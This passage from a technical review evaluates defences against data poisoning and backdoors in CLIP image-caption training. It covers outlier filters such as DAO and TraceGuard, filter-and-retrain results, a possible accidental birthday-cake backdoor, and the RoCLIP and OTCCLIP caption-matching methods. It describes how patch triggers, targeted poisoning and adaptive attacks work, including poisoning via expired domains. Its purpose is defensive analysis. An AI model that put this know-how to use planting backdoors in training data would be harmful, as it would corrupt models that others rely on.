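The plain similarity filter does about as well as TraceGuard on four of the six attacks. TraceGuard, which is more complex, does better against the other two, BadCLIP++ and the C² Attack, where the similarity filter finds few poisoned samples.

Li and colleagues' results for Huang and colleagues' detector contradict the original ones. Huang and colleagues needed to discard only 0.25% of clean pairs to catch 95% of the patch poison, but in Li and colleagues' test the detector removed 4.8% of the poison and 5.0% of the clean data, which is no better than random removal. Most likely, the scoring model had not learned the trigger. A CLIP model trained on 100,000 pairs learns far less than one trained on 2.3 million, and a public model that never saw the poison would not isolate it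 at all. Li and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the representations. If this explanation is right, their result is weak evidence about million-pair datasets, but it suggests that outlier scores may fail on small ones.

Training on the filtered data mostly confirmed the detection results. For targeted poisoning, attack success fell from 100% to zero. For BadCLIP++, attack success averaged 4.2% over three training runs, whereas removing the same number of pairs at random left it above 87%. Filtering clearly failed against ToxicTextCLIP, where TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison but attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing only the detected poison left attack success at 79.0%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

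TraceGuard also discards clean data. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% in those from a mixture of sources. It does not need to know the poisoning rate, but its performance depends on that rate. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four nonzero rates they tried below 5%. An attacker who buys expired domains would poison only a small fraction of 5% of the data.

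## Removing the suspects and retraining

A detector ranks the pairs, but the defender still has to choose a cutoff. Detection AUC doesn't help, because it measures only how well the pairs are ordered. The scores have no natural boundary, and the defender doesn't know how many pairs are poisoned, if any.

Inspecting the flagged pairs is of limited help because so few of them are poisoned. Even the accurate cut described earlier, which catches 95% of the patch poison in CC3M, flags about 26 clean pairs for every poisoned one. A more cautious defender who removes 10% of the data discards 230,000 pairs, of which at most 230, or one in a thousand, are poisoned. Anyone who checked 100 of those by hand would have about a 90% chance of finding no poison, so finding none is almost no evidence that the dataset wasn't attacked.

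### How much poison the filter leaves

Let $p$ be the initial poisoning rate, $r$ the share of poisoned pairs that the filter catches and $f$ the filtering rate. Out of $n$ pairs, $np(1-r)$ poisoned ones remain in a dataset of $n(1-f)$, so the residual poisoning rate is

$$
p' = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-f}
$$

Random removal takes out poisoned and clean samples at the same rate, so $r = f$ and $p' = p$. At filtering rates up to 10%, the denominator raises $p'$ by at most 11%, so the change from $p$ to $p'$ depends almost entirely on $r$.

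Suppose an attacker poisons 0.1% of the data, and the filter removes 10% of the pairs and catches 85% of the poison. The residual rate is 0.1% × 0.15 / 0.9, or 0.017%, still above the 0.01% that was enough for the patch attack. If the filter catches 95%, the residual rate falls to 0.0056%, which is below 0.01% but more than twice the 0.0025% at which Bansal and colleagues' backdoor worked 95% of the time.

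The table shows how much of the poison a filter must catch to lower the residual rate to each of those two levels if it removes 10% of the data.

| Initial poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs among 2.3 million | Share to catch for 0.01% | Share to catch for 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 230 | 10% | 77.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 91% | 97.8% |
| 0.5% | 11,500 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 23,000 | 99.1% | 99.8% |

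These targets may be too lenient for larger datasets. Carlini and Terzis found that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share for backdoors in datasets of up to 3 million pairs. If that also holds for larger datasets, a low residual rate is not enough. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.01% is 40,000 pairs. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 400, which is a residual rate of about 0.0001% but more than the 300 patched images in Carlini and Terzis's attack. Nobody has tested filter-and-retrain against a backdoor in a dataset of that size.

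### Removing 10% of CC3M

Huang and colleagues ran the main test of filter-and-retrain on millions of pairs. They took the ResNet-50 models they had trained on poisoned versions of CC3M, scored every pair with DAO, removed the highest-scoring 10% and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the rest. Each cell gives the ImageNet figure for the poisoned model, then for the retrained one.

| Attack | Attack success | Zero-shot accuracy | Change (points) | Linear-probe accuracy | Change (points) |
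|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 16.2% | −0.8 | 49.2% → 48.3% | −0.9 |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 16.7% | −0.4 | 49.1% → 48.2% | −0.9 |
| Colour filter | 78.7% → 9.6% | 16.7% → 16.1% | −0.6 | 49.2% → 48.2% | −1.0 |
| Warping | 83.8% → 0.5% | 16.2% → 16.7% | +0.5 | 49.0% → 48.4% | −0.6 |
| Blended image | 75.9% → 0.6% | 16.8% → 15.8% | −1.0 | 49.5% → 48.5% | −1.0 |
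| Striped pattern | 67.3% → 0.2% | 16.3% → 16.4% | +0.1 | 49.0% → 48.1% | −0.9 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% → 0.6% | 16.5% → 16.7% | +0.2 | 49.2% → 46.6% | −2.6 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% → 15.0% | 16.2% → 16.4% | +0.2 | 49.3% → 47.7% | −1.6 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% → 0.0% | 16.8% → 16.3% | −0.5 | not reported | |

Filtering stopped seven of the nine attacks almost completely. The colour filter and the attack with several targets kept some of their effect.

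The detection results limit how much poison can have survived the cut. A poisoned pair that survives a 10% cut must score lower than about a tenth of the clean pairs. DAO's AUC for the colour filter was 99.62%, so poisoned pairs scored lower than clean ones in only 0.38% of comparisons. At most 3.8% of the poisoned pairs, or about 87 of 2,300, can therefore have survived. By the same reasoning, at most about three of the 230 pairs poisoned with the patch can have survived.

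DAO has to discard 11.45% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of the clean-label poison, so a 10% cut must have left more than 5% of that poison, over 80 pairs. Attack success still fell to zero. The colour filter attack still worked on nearly a tenth of the test images with a similar number of poisoned pairs left, or fewer. How much remaining poison a defender can tolerate evidently depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

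Some attacks still work when filtering leaves only a small share of the poison. ToxicTextCLIP, for example, kept its full effect after TraceGuard removed 91% of its poison.

### How much to remove

Huang and colleagues also varied the filtering rate between 1% and 10%. Removing 1% was enough to stop the patch attack. This is expected, because DAO catches 95% of that poison at a false-positive rate of 0.28%, leaving at most about a dozen poisoned pairs. They conclude that 5% is enough for the other triggers, which slightly overstates the result, because two of the attacks in the table still worked some of the time at 10%. Zero-shot accuracy changed little across this range.

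They advise adjusting the cut until the balance between accuracy and security is acceptable. But a defender can test only the retrained model's accuracy, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. In practice, the defender can decide how much accuracy to give up and remove as much data as that allows. If removing 10% of the data lowers linear-probe accuracy by about a point, a large cut is the sensible default.

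Removing a fixed percentage of samples fails when the attacker has poisoned more than that percentage. Li and colleagues removed 5% of a dataset in which 20% of the samples were poisoned with BadCLIP++. Even a perfect ranking would have removed only a quarter of the poisoned samples, leaving 15.8% of the remaining data poisoned. Attack success after training was 97.6%. TraceGuard, which sets the filtering rate from the data, reduced attack success to 4.0%.

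In a separate comparison over five attacks, some of them on models that generate text, a fixed 5% cut left attack success between 59% and 100%, while TraceGuard kept it to at most 3.2%. An adaptive cut is therefore useful when poison is plentiful, but less so for web-scale data, where the attacker can probably poison only a small share. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison when the poisoning rate was low, and changing the cut can't fix a ranking that puts poisoned samples in the wrong place.

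### What the retrained models lost

Huang and colleagues conclude that removing 10% of the data does not significantly affect clean performance. The zero-shot results are consistent with that. Accuracy rose in four cases and fell in five, by 0.3 points on average.

But these results are too noisy to rule out a modest loss. The nine poisoned models give a rough measure of the noise because at most 0.1% of their training data differs from the clean set, too little to affect ordinary accuracy much. Their accuracies still range from 16.2% to 17.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The difference between two such models would then have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which is also about the standard deviation of the nine changes in the table. Filtering could therefore have lowered accuracy by half a point in any one case, and the loss would be indistinguishable from noise.

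Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. They estimate about 100 GPU-hours for each training run and 900 for filtering and retraining against nine attacks, which is enough for one retrained model per attack.

Linear-probe accuracy is a steadier measure, and on ImageNet it fell in all eight cases. The poisoned models scored between 49.0% and 49.5%, while the best retrained model reached 48.5%. If filtering had no effect, the chance of accuracy falling in all eight cases would be 1 in 256. The average loss was 1.2 points, or 0.9 without the two attacks that used three triggers.

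So the claim of no effect is wrong for the linear probe, though the effect is small. The zero-shot results are also compatible with a proportional loss. The linear probe loses 1.2 points from 49, or about 2.4%, and 2.4% of a zero-shot accuracy of 16.6% is 0.4 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

On the six other image datasets that Huang and colleagues tested, most linear-probe changes were small and went in both directions. The exceptions were again the models from the two attacks with three triggers. Both lost more than six points on CIFAR-10 (74.2% to 68.0% and 75.3% to 68.9%), and one lost seven points on a set of food photographs. Huang and colleagues don't explain these drops. Each result comes from a single run, so the drops could be due to chance or to real harm from filtering.

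Chen and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy from DAO filtering. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, their models averaged 56.1% zero-shot accuracy after filtering, against 58.9% with no defence. This 2.8-point drop is weak evidence about the loss when training from scratch, because the team appears to have fine-tuned pretrained models and its DAO figures have the problems described earlier.

Their test of CASCADE's first stage alone is a better warning against removing too much. That stage keeps only the pairs it confidently accepts as clean, and the resulting models averaged 30.2%. The BadCLIP backdoor still worked 89.3% of the time because the surviving poison was among the pairs that looked cleanest.

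Removing the poison can also change accuracy. Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose from 39.5% to 50.3% after TraceGuard filtered out a 2026 attack called the Text-Guided Backdoor. When they removed the same number of pairs at random, it was 39.8%. For BadCLIP++, clean accuracy on an easier test fell to 94.5% after filtering, but it was no higher (94.1%) when they removed exactly the poisoned pairs, so the filter's mistakes did not cause that loss.

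### Why discarding 230,000 pairs costs so little

Part of the answer is that some of the discarded pairs were useless. Huang, Erfani and colleagues explain in *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, their detector's project page, that many links in a web dataset have expired and some now return a placeholder picture with a message such as "this image is no longer available". The download succeeds, so the software treats the mismatched image and caption as a valid pair.

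Such pairs can do some harm in training. If a batch contains the same placeholder twice with two different captions, both copies have the same representation. The contrastive loss then pushes that representation to be closer to the first caption than the second and also closer to the second than the first, which is impossible whatever the model's parameters.

These pictures probably explain only part of why filtering leaves accuracy intact, though Huang and colleagues give them as the reason. The researchers don't count the placeholders, and their method can catch only a limited number of copies of any one picture. Once a picture makes up more than about 0.8% of the dataset, or 18,000 pairs, a typical batch of 2,048 contains sixteen other copies of it, and it no longer looks isolated. So one common placeholder could account for less than a tenth of the 230,000 discarded pairs, but many different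 placeholders from different websites could add up to more.

A simpler explanation is that losing a tenth of a dataset never lowers accuracy much. Huang and colleagues' patch-poisoned ResNet-50 reached 27.1% accuracy when trained on CC12M and 17.0% when trained on CC3M. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of dataset size between those two points, losing a random tenth of CC3M would lower accuracy by about 0.6 points. This estimate is rough because the datasets differ in more than size, but the average observed loss of 0.3 points is not far below it, and noise could account for the difference.

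Retraining on a random 90% of the data would distinguish between the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report that control. Their results show that removing 10% of CC3M does little harm to the model's performance, not that the discarded pairs were less useful for training than the ones they kept. The same cut could do more harm on a cleaner dataset, or one that the maintainers have already filtered for quality.

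### The birthday cake, and what filtering does about it

Some of the pairs that a filter removes from an unpoisoned dataset may be worth removing anyway. For example, the 798 birthday-cake pictures in CC3M may have given models an accidental backdoor, though the strength of the evidence depends on the search that Huang and colleagues used to reconstruct the trigger.

The search pastes a pattern $\Delta$ onto an image $x$ through a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel:

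$$
x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x
$$

It then adjusts the mask and the pattern over 250 steps to minimise

$$
-\,\text{sim}\big(f_I(x'), z_t\big) + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 + \beta\big(\text{TV}(m) + \text{TV}(\Delta)\big)
$$

Here $f_I$ is the image encoder and $z_t$ is the representation of the cake caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The first term pulls the altered images towards the caption. (The paper prints this term without the minus sign, and that version would push them away.) The second term penalises a large mask, and the total variation, TV, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If a small, smooth pattern can move almost any image to the caption, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

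Huang and colleagues scored the result by adding the cake caption to the 1,000 ImageNet classes as an option and pasting the pattern onto every image in the ImageNet validation set. The cake patterns worked on more than 90% of the images, while the great white shark patterns from the control searches worked on fewer than half.

The case for a real backdoor is good but incomplete. The search begins with a mask that covers the whole image and a pattern that is one of the cake pictures, so at the first step every test image is replaced by the cake, and any competent model would choose the cake caption. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the mask then shrinks, and Huang and colleagues don't report its final size. A fairer control than the shark would be to run the cake search on a model trained without the 798 images. If the pattern worked there too, the supposed backdoor would be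 ordinary recognition of a cake.

The finding is useful to a defender either way, because the cake images ranked among the most suspicious in the dataset. A 10% cut would remove them, along with any shortcut they had taught the model. Counting repeated captions would also find them, and it takes less compute because it needs no trained model. The cake images also make false positives harder to define. In an experiment, researchers count these pairs as clean because they didn't plant them, although the pairs may have the same effect as poison.

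### Rare images that deserve to stay

Outlier scores measure how unusual an image is, but an unusual image can be good training data. Almost no single subject reaches 0.8% of a web dataset, so most images avoid a high score only because related images lie nearby. A ceremonial object from a small community may have nothing similar in the batch, which would give it a score much like a poisoned image's. SLOF and DAO correct for sparse regions, but this doesn't help an isolated image whose nearest neighbours belong to a dense group.

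Research on outlier detection in other fields gives reason to expect this. *FairOD* (2020) argues that outlier detectors tend to flag social minorities because they are designed to find statistical minorities. In its simulations, the smaller group's outlier scores rose as the difference in group size grew. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) makes a similar argument and proposes FairLOF, a fairer version of the local outlier factor, from which SLOF derives, with slightly lower detection quality. But web image-caption pairs have no group labels, so a defender who wanted to equalise removal rates would first have to guess who or what each pair shows.

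The closest evidence from image-caption data comes from *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which studied a filter that removes pairs with low image-caption similarity from CommonPool, the DataComp project's web dataset. The filter removed data related to LGBTQ+ people, women and non-Western regions at higher rates. It often made existing imbalances worse, because the groups with the least data lost the largest share of it. The result doesn't carry over directly to DAO, which scores samples by how isolated they are rather than by how well the caption fits the image, but it shows that a filter can remove groups unevenly even when it makes no reference to them.

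Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for outlier filtering of CLIP data. Losing a few hundred rare images would hardly change average ImageNet accuracy, and many of the subjects at risk are not ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that harmless rare examples can receive extreme scores and that removing more from some sources than others could change what a dataset contains. Their results give this concern some support, since TraceGuard removed a much larger share of a poison-free dataset when the data came from several sources. A defender can check for uneven removal before retraining by counting the removed pairs by source, language and subject.

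## RoCLIP, which pairs images with substitute captions during training

Yang and colleagues published RoCLIP, a robust training method, in 2023. It keeps every image-caption pair, but in some passes through the data it trains each image with a caption from another pair. The model therefore trains less often on the planted images and captions together.

### How the caption pool works

RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption representations that the text encoder has already computed. The pool starts with randomly chosen captions and is 2% of the size of the dataset, so a dataset of one million pairs has a pool of 20,000.

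In every epoch, RoCLIP first alters the images and captions slightly, which is called augmentation. It crops, flips and blurs images, shifts their colours or turns them grey. In the captions, it replaces words with synonyms, swaps words or deletes them. In most epochs, the model then trains on the altered pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss. In every $K$-th epoch, RoCLIP handles each batch differently:

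1. It computes the representation $z_j^I$ of each altered image.
2. It finds the caption in the pool that lies nearest to the image, $\text{nn}(j) = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \lVert z_j^I - z_p^T \rVert_2$.
3. It adds the batch's own captions to the pool and drops the same number of the oldest ones.
4. It trains the model as if each image and its nearest caption were a pair.

All the vectors have length one, so the nearest caption is also the most similar one. The loss is

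$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoCLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_{\text{nn}(j)}^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_{\text{nn}(k)}^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_{\text{nn}(k)}^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_{\text{nn}(k)}^T\rangle/\tau)}
$$

This is the CLIP loss with a substitute in place of each image's own caption. The wrong answers are the substitutes matched to the other images in the batch. This creates a small problem when two dog photos get the same substitute, because that caption is both the right answer and a wrong answer for each photo. Neither photo's term in the first sum can then fall below log 2, however good the model is.

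RoCLIP matches images to captions in the pool before adding the batch's own captions, so an image almost never gets its own caption. The pool also changes quickly, with about 40 batches of 512 replacing all 20,000 captions.

### A deer with a truck caption

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a deer picture that they planted 15 times with captions about trucks. The similarities below are made up to show what RoCLIP does with one of those pairs.

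| Caption | Where it is | Similarity to the deer image |
|---|---|---|
| "a pickup truck parked by a barn" | planted with the deer | 0.20 |
| "a deer in a snowy field" | pool | 0.35 |
| "sunrise over a forest" | pool | 0.25 |
| "a truck on a mountain road" | pool | 0.15 |

In an ordinary epoch, the loss pulls the deer image towards the pickup truck caption. In a matching epoch, the nearest caption in the pool describes a deer in a snowy field, so the loss pulls the image back towards other deer.

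Now suppose a few ordinary epochs have raised the image's similarity to truck captions in general to 0.40. The nearest caption in the pool is then the one about the truck on a mountain road, and the matching epoch strengthens the false association. So RoCLIP has to be applied before the model has learned that association.

The pool contains both honest and planted truck captions. If an attacker plants 50 truck captions in a million pairs, a 2% pool holds one of them on average. If the attacker plants 10,000, it holds about 200. The defence works only as long as the deer image is closer to a non-truck caption in the pool than to any of the truck captions.

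In the actual run, most clean images got substitute captions from the same category as their own, and the planted deer images mostly got captions about something other than trucks.

### Poisoned pairs lag behind only while they are rare

RoCLIP relies on the observation that, early in training, the representations of poisoned images and their captions become similar more slowly than those of clean pairs. Yang and colleagues explain this by how training updates add up. Thousands of dog photos with dog captions update the model in much the same direction, so it quickly learns to connect them. A deer photo with a truck caption updates the model in a different direction, so training on other deer and truck pairs does little to reinforce the mismatched pair.

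However, Li and colleagues' analysis of training updates implies that poisoned pairs also reinforce one another, and this effect should grow with the number of poisoned pairs. The RoCLIP paper supports this with figures from a test of a rival defence that removes pairs with low image-caption similarity. Yang and colleagues measured the similarities at epoch 1, when they found the widest gap between clean and poisoned pairs. They knew which pairs they had planted, so they could set the cutoff to remove a chosen share of the poisoned pairs and count the clean pairs lost.

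| Poisoning rate | Clean pairs lost at 75% of poison removed | Clean pairs lost at 95% of poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

If the poisoned pairs were indistinguishable from the clean ones, removing 75% of them would also remove 75% of the clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.005%, it removes much less, so the poisoned pairs' scores do lag behind. At 0.1% the order has reversed, at least at the top of the range, since a quarter of the poisoned pairs score higher than 98% of the clean ones. The observation behind RoCLIP therefore seems to hold at about 0.01% and below, and even at 0.01% the two groups overlap heavily. This fits the later SafeCLIP paper's finding that one epoch at that rate makes the two groups inseparable.

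This is a problem for RoCLIP because the model trains on the poisoned pairs at least once before matching starts. In the published algorithm, the first matching epoch is the third if $K = 3$ and the second if $K = 2$. At a rate of 0.1% or more, the deer image could already be close to truck captions by then, and matching would make things worse.

Yet RoCLIP stopped attacks at 0.5%, most likely because of augmentation. Yang and colleagues say augmentation is especially helpful in the ordinary epochs, and their similarity test appears to have used plain CLIP training without it.

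They also trained models on the filtered data at the lowest rate. After filtering removed 75% or 85% of the poison, targeted poisoning still worked on more than half of the targets, compared with 12.5% for RoCLIP. But similarity under a half-trained, poisoned model is a poor filter, so this result is weak evidence about filtering by outlier scores.

### Attack success on a million pairs

For the main experiments, Yang and colleagues drew a million pairs at random from CC3M and trained a ResNet-50 for 24 epochs in batches of 512, with $K = 3$. For targeted poisoning, they chose 16 images and added each to the training data with 50 captions from a wrong class. For the backdoor, they put a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of 150 images. RoCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and the success rate of the backdoor from 78% to 0%.

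The backdoor figure is more reliable than the targeted one because it comes from 300 test images. The targeted figure comes from 16 images, two of which were still misclassified. If the 16 were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate between about 2% and 38%. But they all came from one training run, so the uncertainty is greater.

The researchers used the matching loss every second epoch ($K = 2$) against stronger targeted poisoning. Attack success was 0% at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.5%, and 12.5% at 1%. Without a defence, it was 100% at all four rates. The claim that RoCLIP withstands 1% poison is based on these results, which don't cover backdoors.

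The poisoning rates are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues give a rate of 0.005% for their main targeted attack, which is 50 captions in a million. But 50 captions for each of 16 images would be 800 pairs, or 0.08%. They seem to count the poison per target, in which case the datasets contained more poison than stated and RoCLIP did better than it appears to. They don't say whether the 1% attack also had 16 targets. If it did, with 10,000 captions each, planted pairs would have made up a large share of the dataset.

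RoCLIP may delay an attack more than it prevents one, because each ordinary epoch still exposes the model to the poisoned pairs. A 24-epoch run includes 16 ordinary epochs with $K = 3$ and 12 with $K = 2$, and a longer run includes more. Yang and colleagues stopped at 24 epochs partly because longer training makes the model easier to poison. Others have trained CLIP models for longer, with OpenAI using 32 epochs and Bansal and colleagues using 64.

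The team tested other triggers on a smaller scale, with 100,000 pairs and 30 epochs.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended image | 0.09% | 28.0% | 0.33% |
| Warping | 0.256% | 43.4% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.512% | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The caption pool can explain little of the clean-label result. The planted captions accurately describe their images, so the pool caption nearest to a banana photo with the trigger is probably also about bananas. Matching the photo with that caption leaves the link between trigger and class intact. Augmentation probably provided most of the protection in that case.

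An attacker who knows about the pool could choose a target class that resembles the image. If a planted dog picture has cat captions, its nearest caption in the pool may well be about a cat. Yang and colleagues tested this attack on eight pairs of similar categories, including cat and dog, soccer and basketball, and hammer and screwdriver, and report that RoCLIP still worked. Restricting the attacker to similar classes is also a benefit, since getting a dog classified as a cat is less useful to the attacker than getting any image classified as any chosen class.

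The RoCLIP paper also tested the single-modality losses that Bansal and colleagues had used to repair a poisoned model, applying them from the start of training on 100,000 poisoned pairs. The losses cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 25% but left the backdoor attack's at 49%, whereas RoCLIP reduced both to zero.

### What RoCLIP does to accuracy

Yang and colleagues summarise the effect on accuracy as a gain of up to 10% on linear probes and similar zero-shot performance. The first half is roughly right for $K = 3$. Linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of ten image datasets, by 5.9 points on average over all ten, and on ImageNet it went from 22.2% to 24.1%. (They say it rose on all ten, but on a set of flower photographs it fell from 99.5% to 99.2%.)

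The second half is too generous. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6% with RoCLIP, a loss of almost a third. Average accuracy over the ten datasets fell only about one point, from 10.4% to 9.3%, but on five of them (flowers, pets, cars, aircraft and textures) accuracy had little room to fall, because ordinary CLIP trained on a million pairs scores within two points of random guessing. On the five where CLIP had measurably learned something, RoCLIP lost accuracy on four and gained on one, CIFAR-100.

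The stronger setting costs much more. The table compares the two settings on the four datasets for which the team reports both.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ordinary CLIP | 34.9% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 34.9% |
| Zero-shot, RoCLIP with $K = 3$ | 30.1% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| Zero-shot, RoCLIP with $K = 2$ | 21.3% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Linear probe, ordinary CLIP | 70.5% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 70.4% |
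| Linear probe, RoCLIP with $K = 3$ | 79.0% | 57.8% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| Linear probe, RoCLIP with $K = 2$ | 69.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 59.8% |

With $K = 2$, the linear-probe gains disappear, and zero-shot accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of images of everyday objects, falls by half. The setting that withstood 1% poison therefore has a different trade-off between robustness and accuracy from the one in the headline claim, and Yang and colleagues give no ImageNet accuracy for it. They list the same CIFAR accuracies at every poisoning rate from 0.005% to 1%, so they probably measured them on a single model. When they used $K = 2$ on the full CC3M for the SafeCLIP paper, they also found a large drop in performance.

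### Augmentation supplies the gain

RoCLIP differs from ordinary CLIP in two ways: it pairs images with substitute captions, and it trains with augmentation. To separate their effects, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. They used 100,000 image-caption pairs, with 15 pairs planted for targeted poisoning and 90 for a backdoor.

| Training | CIFAR-10 linear probe | CIFAR-100 linear probe | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
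|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.1% | 37.4% | 75% | 42.3% |
| Pool only | 60.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Augmentation only | 72.9% | 48.4% | 12.5% | 0.33% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |

Augmentation alone raises accuracy by 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100. Adding the pool reduces those gains by 5.8 and 8.8 points, respectively. Augmentation without the pool is therefore the better choice for accuracy, and the pool is worth adding only if its protection against poisoning justifies the loss.

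The evidence for the caption pool as a defence is weaker than RoCLIP's reputation suggests. The pool alone reduces the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to zero. But augmentation alone reduces the backdoor's success rate to 0.33%. Adding the pool lowers that to zero and stops targeted poisoning on the one target in eight where augmentation failed. With so few targets, the improvement against targeted poisoning could be chance. Yang and colleagues don't report results for augmentation alone against the 0.5% and 1% attacks, where the pool might matter more.

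It makes sense that augmentation helps more against the patch, because a random crop often cuts off a patch in the corner, and blurring or recolouring changes what is left of it. But a particular deer is still recognisable in a cropped photo, so its planted captions keep their effect. An attacker could probably adapt by placing the patch in the middle or repeating it across the image.

### Why a substitute caption loses detail

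Suppose the caption of a clean photo is "a border collie jumping over a fence at dusk". The nearest caption in the pool might be "a dog playing in the park", which roughly describes the photo but omits the breed, the fence and the time of day. A larger pool makes a close match more likely, but rare words will often be missing. If one caption in 100,000 names a particular breed, a pool of 20,000 captions has only about an 18% chance of including one that names it.

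The matching also tends to reinforce what the model has already learned, including its mistakes. RoCLIP picks the caption most similar to the image according to the current model, so an image the model misinterprets gets a caption that fits the mistake, when the image's own caption could have corrected it. Substitute captions can also teach the model less about specific words. If photos of border collies are mostly paired with general dog captions, the model may still learn to distinguish the breed by sight but learn less about what people call it.

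This would explain why zero-shot accuracy falls more than linear-probe accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy depends on the link between images and class names, and ImageNet has many classes that differ only in such details. A linear probe needs only useful image features, which augmentation improves.

The ablations are consistent with this. The pool lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has broad classes such as "dog" and "truck". When Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool from 0.2% to 2% and then 20% of the dataset, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 34.9% to 39.6% and then 41.1%, still more than seven points below augmentation alone. The defence worked equally well at all three sizes and the time required hardly changed, so there is little reason to choose a small pool.

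### OTCCLIP matches captions by their parts

A later method, OTCCLIP, tries to find better substitute captions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that RoCLIP matches badly because it reduces each image and each caption to a single vector, which hides details. OTCCLIP compares regions of an image with individual words, or tokens, in a caption.

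To combine these comparisons into one score, they use optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to move goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations as cheaply as possible. The $n$ image regions are the sources and the $m$ tokens are the destinations. Each region sends out a weight of $1/n$ and each token receives $1/m$. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between region $u$ and token $v$, moving one unit between them costs $1 - S_{uv}$, and the distance between the image and the caption is the cost of the cheapest plan:

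$$
M = \min_{T}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{m} T_{uv}\,(1 - S_{uv}), \qquad T_{uv} \ge 0,\quad \sum_{v} T_{uv} = \frac{1}{n},\quad \sum_{u} T_{uv} = \frac{1}{m}
$$

Suppose an image has two regions, a deer and some trees, and each region has a similarity of 0.8 to its own word and 0.2 to the other region's word. The distance between a region and a word is one minus their similarity. For the caption "deer, trees", the optimal plan sends each region to its own word, and the total distance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. For "truck, trees", the trees still match, but the deer has to go to "truck". If their similarity is 0.1, the total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The constraint on the tokens exposes the mismatch because every word has to receive its share, so a good match on the trees can't make up for a poor match on "truck".

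OTCCLIP picks the caption in the pool with the lowest transport cost. Computing this cost exactly for every image and caption would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with Sinkhorn iteration. The matching takes place every second epoch, as in RoCLIP with $K = 2$. They also add two losses. One reduces the transport cost between an image and its caption, so that a region which fits no word has less influence. The other applies the same calculation within an image and within a caption, to preserve the relations between their parts. It is unclear what the model learns from this second loss, since an exact solution would match every region to itself at zero transport cost.

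The RoCLIP paper reports these attack success rates for a ResNet-50 trained for 32 epochs on a million image-caption pairs from CC3M, with a pool of 10,000 captions.

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 56.25% | 0% |
| Patch | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% |
| Clean-label patch | 71.0% | 5.31% | 0% |
| Blended image | 99.3% | 23.71% | 0.3% |
| Warping | 97.42% | 26.27% | 0% |

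On two smaller datasets with more carefully written captions, OTCCLIP stopped every attack except targeted poisoning on MSCOCO, where 6.25% of attempts succeeded.

The RoCLIP column is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Zhang and colleagues give the targeted poisoning rate as 0.05% in one sentence and imply 0.5% in another. With $K = 2$ and a million pairs, the original RoCLIP experiments had an attack success rate of 0% at both poisoning rates, and Yang and colleagues' own retest for the SafeCLIP paper also found 0% at the 0.05% poisoning rate. If Zhang and colleagues trained RoCLIP for 32 epochs, as they did OTCCLIP, the extra epochs could partly explain the discrepancy. They also used a different batch size and learning rate.

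The accuracy comparison has a different problem.

| | Zero-shot ImageNet | Zero-shot, average of ten datasets | ImageNet linear probe | Linear probe, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 9.6% | 10.4% | 22.2% | 48.8% |
| RoCLIP | 6.6% | 9.3% | 24.1% | 54.7% |
| OTCCLIP | 10.5% | 13.1% | 25.4% | 56.7% |

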